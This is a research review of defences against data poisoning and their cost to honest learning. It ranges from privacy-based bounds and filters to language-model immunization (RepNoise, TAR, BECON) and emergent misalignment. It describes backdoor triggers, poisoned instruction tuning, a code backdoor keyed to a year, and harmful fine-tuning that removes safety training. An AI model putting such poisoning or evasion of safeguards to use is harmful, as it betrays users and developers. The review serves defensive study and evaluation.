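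An invented example shows how much the choice of reference matters. Suppose an undefended model has a loss of 0.05 on a certain digit after clean training. A weak attack raises this loss to 0.15, and a strong one raises it to 2.05. The "defended" model is a program that ignores its training data and gives every digit a 50% chance of being a 3, so its loss is always 0.69.

| Measure | Weak attack | Strong attack |
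|---|---|---|
| Rise in the program's own loss | 0 | 0 |
| Vulnerability | 6.4 | 0.32 |
| Friendly fire, *T* = 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The program is a perfect defence when compared with its own clean version. It is a terrible defence against the weak attack when compared with the undefended model, but by the same comparison it appears to remove two-thirds of the strong attack's harm. Vulnerability counts weak learning against a defence, but a model that has learned nothing still scores below 1 when the attack does more harm than learning nothing would. A low vulnerability score therefore means little without the friendly fire score, which reveals the program's failure to learn in both cases.

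Comparing private models only with each other is still useful to some developers. Oprea and Jagielski accept that the theorem helps those who have to use differential privacy anyway, perhaps for regulatory reasons, and want to know how much poison the model can withstand. The privacy requirement would lower their models' accuracy with or without an attacker.

The bound can also favour weak learners when researchers turn it into a guarantee. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) applies it to decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of tests. The guaranteed accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by *e*^(−*xε*), where *x* is the number of poisoned examples. On the california dataset, a tree with *ε* = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 69.2% and a guaranteed accuracy of 14.0% if 0.1% of the data is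 poisoned. With *ε* = 0.01, the guarantee rose to 45.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

When 0.5% of the data is poisoned, every accuracy guarantee that Vos and colleagues list for their 16 numerical datasets is below 50%. A coin toss would be right half the time at any level of poisoning, which is a better guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and the trees may do much better against real attacks, but any ranking of learners by these guarantees should include random guessing as a baseline.

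The private trees did much better in a real attack. Vos and colleagues trained them to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and planted a backdoor by adding 0s with a pattern in one corner and the label "1". With 0.01% of the training set poisoned, about one image in 11,200, the backdoor worked almost every time on an ordinary tree. On the private trees, it worked less than 20% of the time on average, even with 1% poisoned. The ordinary tree's clean accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 95.1% for the private trees at *ε* = 0.1 and 77.7% at *ε* = 0.01.

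The result at *ε* = 0.1 is fairly good evidence that noise protects against this attack, since the tree still learned most of the task. Lowering *ε* to 0.01 reduced accuracy by another 17 points and brought little or no further protection. An ordinary tree can split on a single corner pixel and so give one odd image its own prediction. Noise in the choice of splits presumably makes this unlikely, whether the odd image is poisoned or unpoisoned. Telling 0s from 1s is too easy a task to show whether the effect on unpoisoned images matters.

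### The case for shaping gradients

Hong and colleagues make the strongest argument for clipping and noise. They use DP-SGD purely as a defence, often with so little noise that it offers no meaningful privacy. Most of their tests use an attack on a single target. The attacker subtly alters an image or record, keeps its correct label, and adds it to the data that will be used to retrain a trained model.

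Clipping helped a great deal when the attacker could add only one poisoned example. On the shopping data, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time with clipping, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, clipping alone reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy. When Hong and colleagues combined clipping with noise, they got the same protection and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

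Attackers who could add more examples were much harder to stop. On the shopping data, clipping never reduced their success rate below 94%, though it raised the average number of poisoned examples they needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Clipping lowered the model's accuracy by only about 1%. But if the model then needs five times as many examples to learn a false pattern, it may also need five times as many to learn a true pattern that is equally rare.

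Heavy noise reduced these attackers' success rate to 7% on a linear model and to zero on a neural network. But the linear model lost 75% of its accuracy and the network 61%, so the low success rates are hardly evidence of resistance. Hong and colleagues explain that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise eventually drowns out the clean examples. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient of the previous pass over the data, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

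They also tested attacks on overall accuracy, in which the attacker adds four poisoned examples for every ten clean ones. When the poison consisted of pictures of clothes with randomly switched labels, clipping reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack devised by Steinhardt and colleagues, tight clipping increased the drop in accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. Most of the poison in that attack is a single picture of a coat repeated nearly 4,000 times, and clipping limits the influence of each copy without limiting their combined influence.

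One result from Hong and colleagues is hard to explain by slow learning. They trained a model on clean data with clipping and a little noise, then retrained it on poisoned data in the ordinary way. A single poisoned example succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that had never had the defence. Since the retraining used ordinary steps, the protection must come from the model itself. Hong and colleagues did not test whether such a model would also be slow to learn from a single honest example.

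The same gap affects their best figures. They report accuracy over the whole test set, which hardly changes whether the model learns or ignores one unusual picture. A 4% drop in accuracy on FashionMNIST therefore shows that the model still learned about clothes in general. It is not evidence that the defence treats a rare honest picture better than a poisoned one.

These findings partly agree with those of Oprea and Jagielski, since both groups found that moderate clipping often helps. Their results differ on noise, which made logistic regression worse but gave Hong and colleagues some of their best results on neural networks. Oprea and Jagielski point out that other researchers have also found that noise gives neural networks protection beyond what clipping provides, and they leave open why. The reason may be how noise affects the training of large models, in which case the protection would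 not come from the privacy guarantee.

### Stopping early

A developer can also save copies of the model during training and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This helps if the poison takes longer to learn than the task does.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, tested early stopping on attacks meant to ruin a whole model. The attacker changes every training image, usually too slightly to notice, and the network learns to rely on the changes instead of on what the pictures show. The researchers trained a network on each of 25 such versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, and compared its final accuracy on normal pictures with the best it reached during training.

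One well-known attack reduced the network's final accuracy to 8.15%, worse than guessing among ten classes. But the network had reached 57.3% early in training, and the researchers conclude that stopping after the eighth pass makes the poison seven times less effective. Early stopping could recover much less accuracy under other attacks. When the attacker gave every picture of a class the same faint pattern of four coloured blocks, accuracy never rose above 24.5%. In general, the faster the network learned the poison, the lower its best accuracy was. Early stopping is therefore a defence against poison that the network learns slowly, and an attacker who knows about it can design poison that the network learns faster.

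Held-out accuracy is a good signal for when to stop training in this case because the attack lowers it. With a backdoor, which doesn't harm accuracy, a developer checking held-out data would see no reason to stop before the model had learned the backdoor. The developer could still stop early as a precaution, but would give up accuracy without knowing whether there was a backdoor to avoid.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure overall accuracy and do not look at rare honest examples. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on those examples. It studies Just Train Twice, a method meant to help small groups in the data. The method first trains a model deliberately restrained by heavy regularisation (penalties that discourage a close fit) and early stopping, and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second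 model on data in which those examples appear many times.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds, usually against a matching background. The smallest group is water birds on land. After the researchers added a backdoor, the restrained model failed to fit 98.5% of the poisoned examples, which the usual measure would count as high resistance to poison. But the model also misclassified 94.6% of the water birds on land, compared with 5% of the examples in the large groups, so its resistance came almost entirely from failing to learn anything unusual.

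The second stage undoes the resistance. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled as blond or not blond, the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time after both stages. When the researchers removed the poisoned examples from the repeated set by hand, the backdoor worked 0.3% of the time. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was about 79% either way, so repeating the poisoned examples had not helped that group.

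### Removing suspicious examples

Filters remove an example completely instead of reducing its influence. A filter that removes only poison doesn't reduce useful learning, but most filters look for examples that differ from the rest, and these include rare clean examples.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a filter called EPIc, which repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients have few others near them. In most of their tests, it removed the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison, and eventually removed most of both. To find out what this costs, they also ran a version of EPIc that they barred from removing any example from an under-represented group. The results for a backdoor in a tenth of CelebA, where blond men are the smallest group, were:

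| Filter | Accuracy on the worst group | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred from removing small groups | 54.8% | 0.3% | 93.9% |
| Standard | 40.5% | 0.1% | 94.0% |

The fall from 55% to 41% is visible only when each group is measured separately, because the two filters look equally good on attack success and overall accuracy. Both figures are for defended models, so the difference between them shows the harm from removing the minority along with the poison, not the total effect of using a filter.

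The table also shows that the loss was avoidable, since the filter that kept the blond men stopped the attack just as well as the one that removed them. But that filter relied on the researchers specifying which examples belonged to small groups, and most developers don't have that information. On Waterbirds, the falls were smaller, about three to seven percentage points, and some could be due to chance because the researchers ran each experiment only three times.

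Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a theorem about sorting examples by loss, which measures how badly a model fits them. If an attacker mislabels examples from the group the model recognises most confidently, then under certain conditions the poison is very likely to have a higher loss than any honest group, including a small one. This is bad for methods like Just Train Twice, because any threshold low enough to include the minority also includes the poison. The same ordering would help a filter, since a high enough threshold would remove the poison and keep the minority, but that threshold is hard to find without knowing how much poison there is. The theorem also assumes that losses within each group don't vary much, which may not be true of real data.

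Combining a filter with a group method did not solve the problem. When the researchers set the filter to remove nearly all the poison, it left too few minority examples for the group method to work with, but setting it to keep those examples left enough poison for the group method to amplify.

Some recent work on filters reports how they affect honest data. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for collections of captioned images. Besides attack success and clean accuracy, the paper reports how many examples the filter removes when there is no poison and every removal is therefore a mistake. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples when each collection came from a single source, and 20% when the researchers mixed equal numbers of examples from three sources.

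In the mixture, TraceGuard wrongly removed 5.7% of the examples from one part of COCO, a set of photographs with captions written for research, but 41.4% of those from CC3M, a set of images and text collected from the web. On CC3M alone, it had removed only 5%. Two of the three sources in the mixture were parts of COCO, so TraceGuard may have removed so many web images mainly because they were outnumbered.

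*SAGE* (2026) notes that other filters also tend, in practice, to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. It cites an evaluation of five criteria for picking out clean examples in CIFAR-10. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

A filter can do better if it has trusted examples to compare the rest with, but it may need a lot of them. De-Pois uses 20% of the training data as trusted examples by default, and its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrank towards 0.5%. The method in *SAGE* needs only a small verified set, because it uses known poisoned examples as well as known clean ones. Many organisations already have some of both from investigating earlier incidents.

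A small trusted set may contain few or no examples of a rare group, so a filter that relies on it could still mistake that group for poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest balancing the set across groups, which would give the filter clean pictures of blond men for comparison. But someone would first have to know that blond men were the group at risk, then collect and check the pictures.

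## Protected language models and whether they can still be trained for harmless purposes

A developer usually knows some things that a language model must not learn, such as how to help someone commit a violent crime, even if it doesn't know which rare groups its training data contains. It can therefore alter the model before release so that harmful examples have less effect on it later, instead of clipping gradients, stopping early or filtering data.

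Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, several groups of researchers showed that fine-tuning on a little harmful data could undo a model's safety training. If a company fine-tunes models for its customers, a customer can mix harmful examples into the data they submit, which is data poisoning in the usual sense. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so attackers can train it on only harmful examples for as long as they can afford.

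To check that a defence has not simply stopped the model from learning, researchers can fine-tune the protected model and an unprotected one on the same harmless task and compare the results.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call a model immunized if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How to measure it |
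|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmful training never makes the model more harmful than a set limit, or takes more steps to do so than the attacker can afford | Fine-tune on harmful data with many learning rates and amounts of data, then grade the answers |
| Stability | The model does harmless tasks about as well as before | Compare scores on standard benchmarks |
| Generalization | Resistance extends to harmful examples that the defender did not use | Leave one kind of harm out of the defence, then attack with it |
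| Trainability | The model learns harmless tasks as well as an unprotected one, in about the same number of steps | Fine-tune both models on a task they do badly at first |

A model that never changes is perfectly stable, so good benchmark scores after a defence are not evidence that a model can still be trained. A model that learns nothing will still do well on a task it could already do, so the paper recommends testing with tasks that language models of the time did badly without training, such as turning sentences into structured records.

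Trainability is optional in this scheme, because attackers can't train a model that can't learn. But the paper warns that people who want to train such a model for harmless purposes would have a strong reason to remove the defence. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the scheme's four conditions.

A small demonstration in the 2024 paper shows why the fourth is needed. The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 to be bad at predicting harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on 300 harmful questions and answers. GPT-4 graded the model's replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The average after this attack was 1.22, the same as for the original model before any attack, so the defence succeeded by this measure alone. But the protected model also failed to learn a harmless task, turning descriptions of video games into records. A sample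 of its replies shows its writing gradually breaking down into disconnected words during the harmful training, and a grader looking for harmful advice would presumably rate such replies as harmless.

### Harmless training with and without protection

RepNoise, a later defence from the same group, did much better. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) retrain a model to predict harmful answers badly, to keep predicting harmless text well, and to make its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. They added the third aim because a model that has stopped producing harmful text can still hold the information needed to produce it, which lets fine-tuning restore the behaviour quickly.

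They fine-tuned protected and unprotected versions of Llama 2 on five harmless datasets and, separately, on 10,000 harmful questions and answers, with the same learning rate throughout. The harmless scores measure word overlap with the right answer, and the last row is a harmfulness score. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

| Training data | Unprotected | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
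| ViGGO | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.83 |
| E2E NLG | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.25 → 0.74 |
| DART | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.53 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.67 |
| ConvWeather | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.25 |
| Harmful questions | 0.05 → 0.73 | 0.05 → 0.12 |

The protected model learned the harmless tasks about as well as the other model, but its uptake of the harmful behaviour was 0.07 compared with 0.68, as one would expect from selective resistance.

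Another comparison suggests that RepNoise does more than erase knowledge. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, a model with random parameters reached a harmfulness score of 0.47, while a model protected with RepNoise reached only 0.11. Rosati and colleagues don't consider the random model a useful control, because with enough examples it simply mimics the harmful text. Even so, the protected model was harder to train on harmful text than a model with no prior knowledge.

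The results on harmless tasks have two weaknesses as a test of trainability. They were measured at the end of training, when a model that learns slowly may have caught up, but the trainability condition also concerns the number of training steps. The harmless tasks are also very different from the harmful one, so a defence that stopped a model from learning any new way of answering people's questions might still let it learn to write records about video games.

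*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines an immunized model as one that is hard to fine-tune on a harmful task but not on other tasks. The method raises the condition number of the harmful task's loss, which is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least. Fine-tuning tries to reduce the loss in steps. When the ratio is high, steps short enough to be safe in the most sharply curved directions make little progress in the others.

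Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that a high ratio does not guarantee slow learning, because the loss can still fall quickly if the slope at the starting point is steep. Their defence, BECON, raises the ratio and also flattens the harmful loss around the released model. After harmless fine-tuning, the protected and unprotected models had these accuracies:

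| Harmless task | Unprotected | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST2) | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Sorting news stories (AGNEWS) | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.2% | 16.0% |

BECON lost little or no accuracy on two tasks and about an eighth of its accuracy on the third. These are final accuracies, so they don't show how much of each task the models learned during fine-tuning.

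Nguyen and colleagues also ran a poisoning test in which a fifth of 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest taught mathematics. A model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time and got 10.9% of the mathematics right. An earlier defence called Lisa reduced harmful answers to 5.9% but also lowered mathematics accuracy to 9.2%, so weaker learning may explain part of its low harm score. BECON reduced harmful answers to 3.7% and raised mathematics accuracy to 15.4%. Because the harmful and mathematical examples were part of the same training run, this is good evidence that BECON does not cause a general loss of learning.

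Whether BECON appears to help or harm mathematics performance depends on the reference model. With no poison in the data, the model protected with BECON had an accuracy of 16.0%, compared with 12.2% for the model with ordinary safety training and 18.2% for the unprotected model. Studies that report trainability relative to a single undefended model should explain how that model was prepared.

### Whether the protection held

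Attackers can choose their own training settings and retry after failing, so a defence has to work in more than the runs its designers tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether RepNoise and a defence called TAR do so in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

The original RepNoise tests always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated each test five times with the same model, data and settings. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model given the same training. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine but came from favourable runs. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program, the protection failed more consistently.

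Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR first scrambles a model's internal representation of dangerous knowledge, then trains the model against simulated attempts to restore it. In one version of the paper, they claim protection against thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in the abstract published in 2025 they claim hundreds.

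Qi and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The original paper had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before it was protected.

In the runs where TAR held, the first few training steps were very large, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps damaged the model. When they made the training more stable, most of the protection disappeared. If they are right, the model scored low in these runs because it could not learn normally, rather than because it resisted the biology data specifically.

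Harmless training could also undo both defences. After fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its biology knowledge after training on text that the defence was designed to leave alone. The information must therefore still have been in the models. Rosati and colleagues had found no such effect after fine-tuning RepNoise on their structured-record tasks, so the outcome depends on which harmless data someone uses. Trainability is therefore harder to combine with resistance than the four conditions suggest. A model may lose its protection while passing a test of harmless learning, so researchers should test for harm again afterwards.

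The newer version of TAR was also overly cautious about ordinary biology questions. In tests on a wider range of tasks than its designers had used, it did worse than the original model.

Later defences have not solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three protected models on harmful data alone for different lengths of time and measured the percentage of harmful answers:

| Passes over the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
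|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON would rank first in a test after five passes, and RepNoise would rank first after 20. After 100, the two are nearly equal. Higher learning rates had a similar effect to more passes, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. In the learning curve *C* × (1 − e^(−*kt*)), BECON lowers the rate *k* but leaves the ceiling *C* about the same. This may still be useful if attackers can't run many passes. But without a similar curve for training on a harmless way of answering questions, it's hard to know how much of the slowing is specific to harmful training.

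*TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such tests more consistent by running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and measuring both the models' safety and their usefulness on harmless tasks. It says the field has a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation.

### Low-rank adaptation

Many people fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), usually to save memory, but it also limits how much the model can change. It keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 grid of parameters, LoRA trains two thin grids, 1,000 × *r* and *r* × 1,000, and adds their product to the original grid. With a rank *r* of 8, it trains 16,000 parameters instead of a million.

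*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that models trained with LoRA learned less of the new material than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their earlier abilities. The size of the difference varied with the subject and the LoRA rank. After training on 20 billion tokens of computer code, a model trained with LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.617 on tests of its earlier abilities, compared with 0.545 after full fine-tuning. After similar training on mathematics, the scores were almost equal, at 0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with full fine-tuning.

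*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so weaker learning does not fully explain the difference. With high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. This reduced LoRA's forgetting by about four percentage points, but stronger penalties led to less or slower learning.

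Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on poisoned data. They trained BERT-large, an older language model, on six binary classification tasks, planting a backdoor in some runs and flipping the labels of randomly chosen examples in others. LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%, and about equally well on one. But flipped labels reduced LoRA's accuracy more than full fine-tuning's, and the gap grew with the number of flipped labels. Raising LoRA's rank made it more resistant to flipped labels but less resistant to the backdoor.

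The paper explains both results by the number of directions in which training can move the model. A backdoor needs spare capacity, as in Manoj and Blum's analysis, and LoRA leaves fewer spare directions. Flipped labels need none, because they push the model the opposite way along the same directions as the clean examples. Liang and colleagues argue that a simpler learner is easier to disturb in this way. They derive this for a mathematical model of very wide networks, in which LoRA is equivalent to full fine-tuning if its rank equals the width of the layer and its starting values have a certain spread.

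Weak learning could explain both LoRA's resistance to backdoors and its worse results with flipped labels, even though a learner that takes less from every example might be expected to ignore flipped labels too. If 30% of the labels in a two-answer task are flipped, true labels outnumber false ones by 70 to 30, so the net push towards the right answer is only 40% of what it would be with clean labels. A fast learner may still reach high accuracy in the time allowed, while a slow one falls short. The slow learner would also pick up less of a backdoor.

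Liang and colleagues found that LoRA's accuracy on clean data was good at every rank, which is evidence against a large general weakness. However, overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model learns rare patterns, such as a backdoor. Low-rank LoRA also used a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning or high-rank LoRA, so rank was not the only thing that changed. Because the main experiments did not include a harmless rule with an equally rare cue, it remains unclear whether the two findings are one effect.

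### Narrow harmful data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code have gone on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares ways for a company to prevent this while fine-tuning a customer's model, and measures how each affects the model's ability to learn harmless tasks.

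The KL penalty discourages the model from giving words different probabilities than the original model does. The persona vector method adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training, so that the harmful data pushes its parameters less in that direction. Inoculation prompting tells the model to be evil during training but omits the instruction afterwards. Another method mixes in 5% harmless conversations, chosen either at random or because an aligned model predicted them much better than misaligned ones did.

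The first column below gives the average share of misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad code or bad legal, medical or security advice. The others give accuracy on harmless tasks: algebra with the meanings of the operation symbols swapped, questions in Faroese, and school mathematics. The model learned the school mathematics through reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers.

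| Method | Broad misalignment | Swapped symbols | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| No defence | 18.8% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Random harmless data | 2.2% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.1% | 40.3% | not tested |

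The untrained model scores better on misalignment than any model trained with a defence, so the defences also need to be compared on harmless tasks, where some of them impaired learning. With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols, and with persona vectors it ended up worse at mathematics than the untrained model. These failures are far too large to dismiss, although small differences in the swapped-symbol and Faroese results mean little because most of those figures come from single runs.

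The KL penalty did not slow all learning, since the model did slightly better in Faroese with it than without it. Perhaps it mainly stops training from reversing predictions the model already made with high confidence, such as those based on the usual meaning of a plus sign. Harmful examples often require such reversals too, and the penalty resists both kinds in the same way. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often this would matter for real tasks. They also cite work in which misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

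Selected harmless data gave the best overall results, but it protected only against the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects. Without a defence, the models gave misaligned answers to an average of 35.7% of questions on the subject of their harmful training. The figure was 36.3% with the selected data and 19.2% with the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues count the 36.3% as a success because they want customers to be able to teach a model unusual things. For someone worried about poisoning, it means that the defence did not stop the model from fully learning the harmful behaviour it was trained on.

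A low rate of broad misalignment may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting and later training on harmless data can leave a model that behaves well on ordinary questions but badly on questions containing cues from its harmful training. A company that tested such a model only with ordinary questions would miss the bad behavior and release a model with what amounts to a backdoor.

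## Whether larger models are easier to poison or only learn faster

In several experiments, larger models have learned more of the planted behaviour from the same number of poisoned examples, so a developer who wants a model that takes up less poison could choose a smaller one. But larger language models also tend to need fewer examples to learn almost anything. They may take up more poison because they learn faster in general, not because they are particularly vulnerable to harmful data.

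The learning curve *C* × (1 − e^(−*kt*)) illustrates how faster learning alone would look. Suppose a small model and a large one both have a ceiling (*C*) of 90%, with paces (*k*) of 0.2 and 0.6. After three passes over the data, the small model's uptake is 41% and the large one's is 75%. After 15 passes, the figures are 86% and 90%. The gap is widest partway through training and then closes. If the two models also learn a harmless habit at these paces, that habit shows the same gap.

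### Opposite trends in two attacks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned T5, an older language model, to follow instructions, using versions with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In the first attack, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive. The researchers then inserted his name into negative texts from 13 classification tasks not in the training data, and counted how often the models called those texts positive.

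*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate at 40% for the smallest model and nearly 100% for the other two. The final rates can't show which of the two larger models is more vulnerable, because both are close to the maximum. But Wan and colleagues also found that larger models reached the same rate in less training, as one would expect if they learn faster. A harder version of the attack, in which all the poisoned examples had correct labels, reached a rate of 55.6%, compared with 24.8% on the smallest model.

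The second attack was meant to make the models fail at any task whenever the input contained the trigger phrase. The poisoned examples gave the phrase as the right answer. On tasks outside the training data, the trigger lowered the 770-million-parameter model's scores by an average of 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 25.0. An unpoisoned model also lost about eight points, because changing a name in a text can make the reference answer wrong.

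If larger models learned every planted behaviour faster, the second attack should have worked better on them too. However, that experiment measured damage rather than how well the models learned the behaviour in the examples. The poisoned models often gave a single character or an empty answer instead of repeating the phrase. Both experiments also tested the models only on unfamiliar tasks, so the results depend on how far a behaviour spreads as well as how well the model learned it. A larger model might learn to repeat the phrase but do so mainly in the tasks where it saw the poison. Wan and colleagues partly attribute the first result to larger models being better at carrying poisoned information from one task to another, but this explanation doesn't fit the second result well.

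The 3-billion-parameter model also learned the poison later than its ordinary tasks. After two of the ten passes, its accuracy on ordinary held-out data was only 4.5% lower than at the end, but the first attack worked 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% at the end.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor control for comparing model sizes because a model has nearly finished learning its ordinary tasks by the time the poison is on the steep part of its learning curve. A small difference in how fast two models learn can then change attack success by 50 points and accuracy by only five. A harmless association taught with the same number of examples, 100, might show the same 50-point gap, so the gap in attack success does not by itself show a special weakness to poison.

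### Large and small groups

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) study attacks that flip the labels of one subgroup in the training data. Their theory concerns locally dependent learners, whose predictions for any member of a group are close to their predictions for the group as a whole. If the dependence is complete, a learner that minimises its training errors gives every member the group's most common label. An attacker who flips more than half of the group's labels therefore reverses the learner's prediction for the whole group.

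The theorem shows that if a group makes up a share *γ* of the population and the training set has *n* examples, flipping 2*γn* labels causes misclassification with probability 1 − e^(−9*γn*/5). The attack fails only if the group happens to have at least four times as many members as expected. For a group with ten expected members, the chance of this is less than one in 60 million. The attacker's budget is generous, since 2*γn* is twice the group's expected size and would usually cover every label in it.

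The theorem does not include model size. Gupta and colleagues connect the two through other research, which suggests that larger networks memorize more and so may depend more on local examples. Under the majority rule, the same learner also gets the whole group right if most of the labels are true. The theorem therefore describes a learner that follows its examples, whether or not they are labeled correctly.

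The researchers did 1,626 poisoning runs on three datasets. The models predicted people's incomes in Adult, the toxicity of online comments in CivilComments and the gender of celebrities in CelebA. For each group, the researchers subtracted the poisoned model's accuracy from that of a model trained on clean data. When they flipped two-thirds of a group's labels, the largest model's average loss of accuracy was 89% greater than the smallest model's on Adult, 45% greater on CivilComments and 22% greater on CelebA.

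On CivilComments, the difference depended on how many comments the group contained. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, again with two-thirds of the labels flipped:

| Model | Under 200 comments | 200 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Tiny | 1.2 | 27.2 | 83.7 |
| BERT Small | 4.3 | 51.5 | 82.1 |
| BERT Medium | 12.8 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| DistilBERT | 8.4 | 57.9 | 82.9 |

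This is roughly what faster learning would produce. No model learns much about a group from a few examples, and even the smallest learns the false labels from thousands, so the gap appears mostly in mid-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, BERT Tiny lost 2 points and BERT Medium lost 82. A model that can learn a false rule from about 200 comments in a training set of 269,000 can presumably learn a true one from the same number. The pattern was much weaker on CelebA, where the three models lost between 19 and 22 points on the mid-sized groups.

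After poisoning, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 groups in CivilComments, so the larger models' higher starting accuracy does not fully explain why they lost more. But when two-thirds of a group's labels are false, a learner with no other information should get the group wrong. BERT Tiny did well on middle-sized groups because it learned little from their labels.

Gupta and colleagues did not teach the models an unusual but true rule about a group. Doing so would have shown how much of the difference comes from learning in general. They do suggest comparing their results with measures of memorization to find out whether the behaviour is specific to poisoning.

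### Twenty-four language models

Bowen and colleagues criticise the earlier language-model evidence for using only three models from one series and reporting no statistical tests. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so a model saw at most 100 poisoned examples in each of five passes. There were three kinds of poison:

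- helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed with passages from books
- hostile commentary on Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter, also mixed with passages from books
- programs with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2025, mixed with safe programs for 2024

Their main measure is the "learned overall score", a grader's score after training minus the score before it. This is a form of uptake, though it measures the quality of the behaviour as well as its frequency. They then estimated how the learned score changes with the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between series and poison rates. After five passes, the results were:

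| Poison | Range of the grader's score | Coefficient for size | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

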